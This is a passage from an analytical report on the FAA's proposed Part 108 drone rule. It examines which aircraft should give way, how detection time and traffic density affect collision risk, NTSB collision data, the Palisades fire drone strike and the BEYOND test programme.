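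Invented numbers can illustrate how the two sides' remedies compare. Suppose 80 per cent of the manned aircraft that drones meet are broadcasting, and drones avoid 95 per cent of the collisions they would otherwise have with those aircraft. Suppose also that pilots of silent aircraft avoid 10 per cent of the collisions they would otherwise have with drones, which is about the highest rate the Embry-Riddle study suggests for the smallest drones.

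| Arrangement | Collisions remaining, compared with no avoidance |
|---|---|
| 80% of manned aircraft broadcast | 22% |
| Portable devices raise this to 95% | 9% |
| 80% broadcast, and drones carry sensors that avoid 70% of collisions with silent aircraft | 10% |
| Both remedies | 6% |

In the first row, silent aircraft make up a fifth of the traffic but account for about four fifths of the remaining collisions. Devices and sensors do about equally well, so the dispute is largely over who pays. But this result depends heavily on how well the sensors work. If they avoided only 30 per cent of collisions with silent aircraft, the third row would rise to 18 per cent. In Ambrose's account of the reopened comments, neither the device makers nor the drone companies give figures that would fill in this table with real values.

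### When both aircraft move, or neither does

The proposal sets out which aircraft should give way, but the risk of collision also depends on whether each aircraft or its pilot can detect the other. A light aircraft flying at 50 m/s and a drone flying head-on at 30 m/s close at 80 m/s. One operator told GAO that its drones detect broadcasting aircraft a few miles away. At three miles, the drone has about a minute to turn, and it can be out of the way before the pilot could see it.

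Late detection leaves little time to avoid a collision. If a hill blocks the signal and the pilot first sees the drone at 300 metres, less than four seconds remain, while TCAS allows a pilot five seconds to start responding. The pilot may turn even though the drone should yield, and the drone may turn the same way. Aircraft with TCAS avoid this by exchanging messages, but drones generally may not transmit on ADS-B. The proposed rule requires them to broadcast Remote ID, a kind of electronic number plate, which the FAA did not design for pilots. A researcher told GAO that some beacons have enough range for a pilot to react, while others that meet the same standard reach only a fraction as far.

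If a pilot's device fails without warning, neither aircraft might give way, because the pilot expects the drone to yield and nothing prompts the drone to do so. A pilot without a device at least knows not to expect drones to yield. The FAA asked about failure warnings, which would address this problem, and most commenters supported them. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) cautioned that more alerts could distract crews or give them a false sense of security.

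The same outcome is likely over open country when the manned aircraft does not broadcast its position. The drone has priority and may have no sensor that can detect the aircraft, and the pilot probably cannot see the drone. The traffic is then effectively unmitigated, and the gas model gives a fair estimate of the risk. Simulations give the FAA little guidance on this case. The Colorado studies reached different conclusions about who should give way, and neither tested priority that depends on equipment.

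The FAA wants a future system in which all airspace users share their positions, and has told GAO that this would require new technology with two-way communication. GAO found that the agency had set no specific technical milestones for developing the system, and in February 2026 recommended that it set them. Part 108 could take effect years before the system is ready.

### Priority in denser traffic

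None of the four exceptions depends on how many drones are in the air. Class B and C airspace is a proxy for manned traffic, and the population categories are based on the number of people on the ground. Operators would have to tell the FAA roughly how many flights a day they plan in an area, and those with larger fleets would need a certificate, which involves a closer review. These measures apply to each operator separately, and the fact sheet describes no cap on the combined traffic of several operators over the same town.

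The burden of giving way does depend on that total. Ignoring differences in height, the one light aircraft in the gas model example would pass within 500 feet of drones at the following rates if none of them gave way.

| Drones in the box | Drones per square km | Passes within 500 feet, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 6 |
| 100 | 1 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 560 |

A pilot who has to give way to drones meets one every ten minutes when there are ten, about one a minute when there are a hundred, and one every six seconds when there are a thousand. No pilot could give way that often, even with perfect eyesight. Giving drones priority might therefore be tolerable in thin traffic but unworkable even at densities below those in the Vienna simulations.

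Giving priority to the manned aircraft does not remove the problem of density either. If drones had to stay 2,000 feet away from it, about 12 would be inside that distance in the busiest case, and all would have to move at once. Each would leave its reserved airspace and might enter a block that another drone had booked. Sharing flight plans before take-off cannot prevent this, because the plans do not include the manned aircraft. Drones that yield early and by small amounts would disturb the others less, which supports long-range detection whichever aircraft has priority.

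### Collisions so far

Officials at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, told GAO that they had investigated 37 domestic drone incidents between 2006 and October 2024, only five of which were mid-air collisions with manned aircraft.

The count is a weak basis for predicting the effect of Part 108. With only five collisions, the underlying average over the same period could be anywhere from about two to twelve. The count includes only incidents that the NTSB investigated, and pilots may miss a drone strike or mistake it for a bird strike. Pilots report far more drone sightings, but some are mistaken, as was the reported strike near JFK airport. There is also no matching count of the hours that drones spent near manned aircraft, so nobody can calculate a reliable collision rate. Most of those years came before drones routinely flew beyond their operators'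 sight, and drones had to give way throughout the period.

The best-known recent collision happened on 9 January 2025, after the period the count covers, when a small drone hit a Canadian water-bombing aircraft fighting the Palisades fire near Los Angeles. The aircraft landed safely with a hole in its wing but had to be taken out of service for repairs while the fires were still burning. Federal prosecutors said the operator launched the drone from Santa Monica, flew it about 2.5 km towards the fire and lost sight of it. He pleaded guilty to flying it unsafely.

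Flight restrictions already barred drones from the area, so a different rule on priority would not have prevented this collision. But it shows what can happen when an operator flies a drone out of sight with no means of detecting other aircraft and the other aircraft's crew has little chance of seeing the drone. Under Part 108, operators would fly with approved equipment and procedures, so their risk should be much lower than that of someone breaking the rules, though the historical count cannot show how much lower.

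The proposed rule could produce better data. Operators would have to report total flight hours, which would supply the missing denominator, along with losses of control and any damage above $500. The FAA's fact sheet does not list close passes or avoidance manoeuvres among the events to be reported. These would be much more common than collisions and would show sooner whether drones and pilots were giving way as the rule requires.

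The FAA also runs BEYOND, a programme in which selected participants test flights beyond the operator's sight. Its first phase ended in 2025, and on 27 August 2026 the agency announced a second with up to eight new participants (AirPro News, *FAA Launches BEYOND Phase 2 to Expand Drone Integration*, 2026). The new phase will cover airports, controlled airspace and cross-border flights (Daleo, *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*, 2026). Tests near airports could produce useful encounters quickly because manned traffic is heaviest there. They would reveal less about crop dusters, gliders and balloons in uncontrolled airspace, where the proposal would most often require the manned aircraft to give way.
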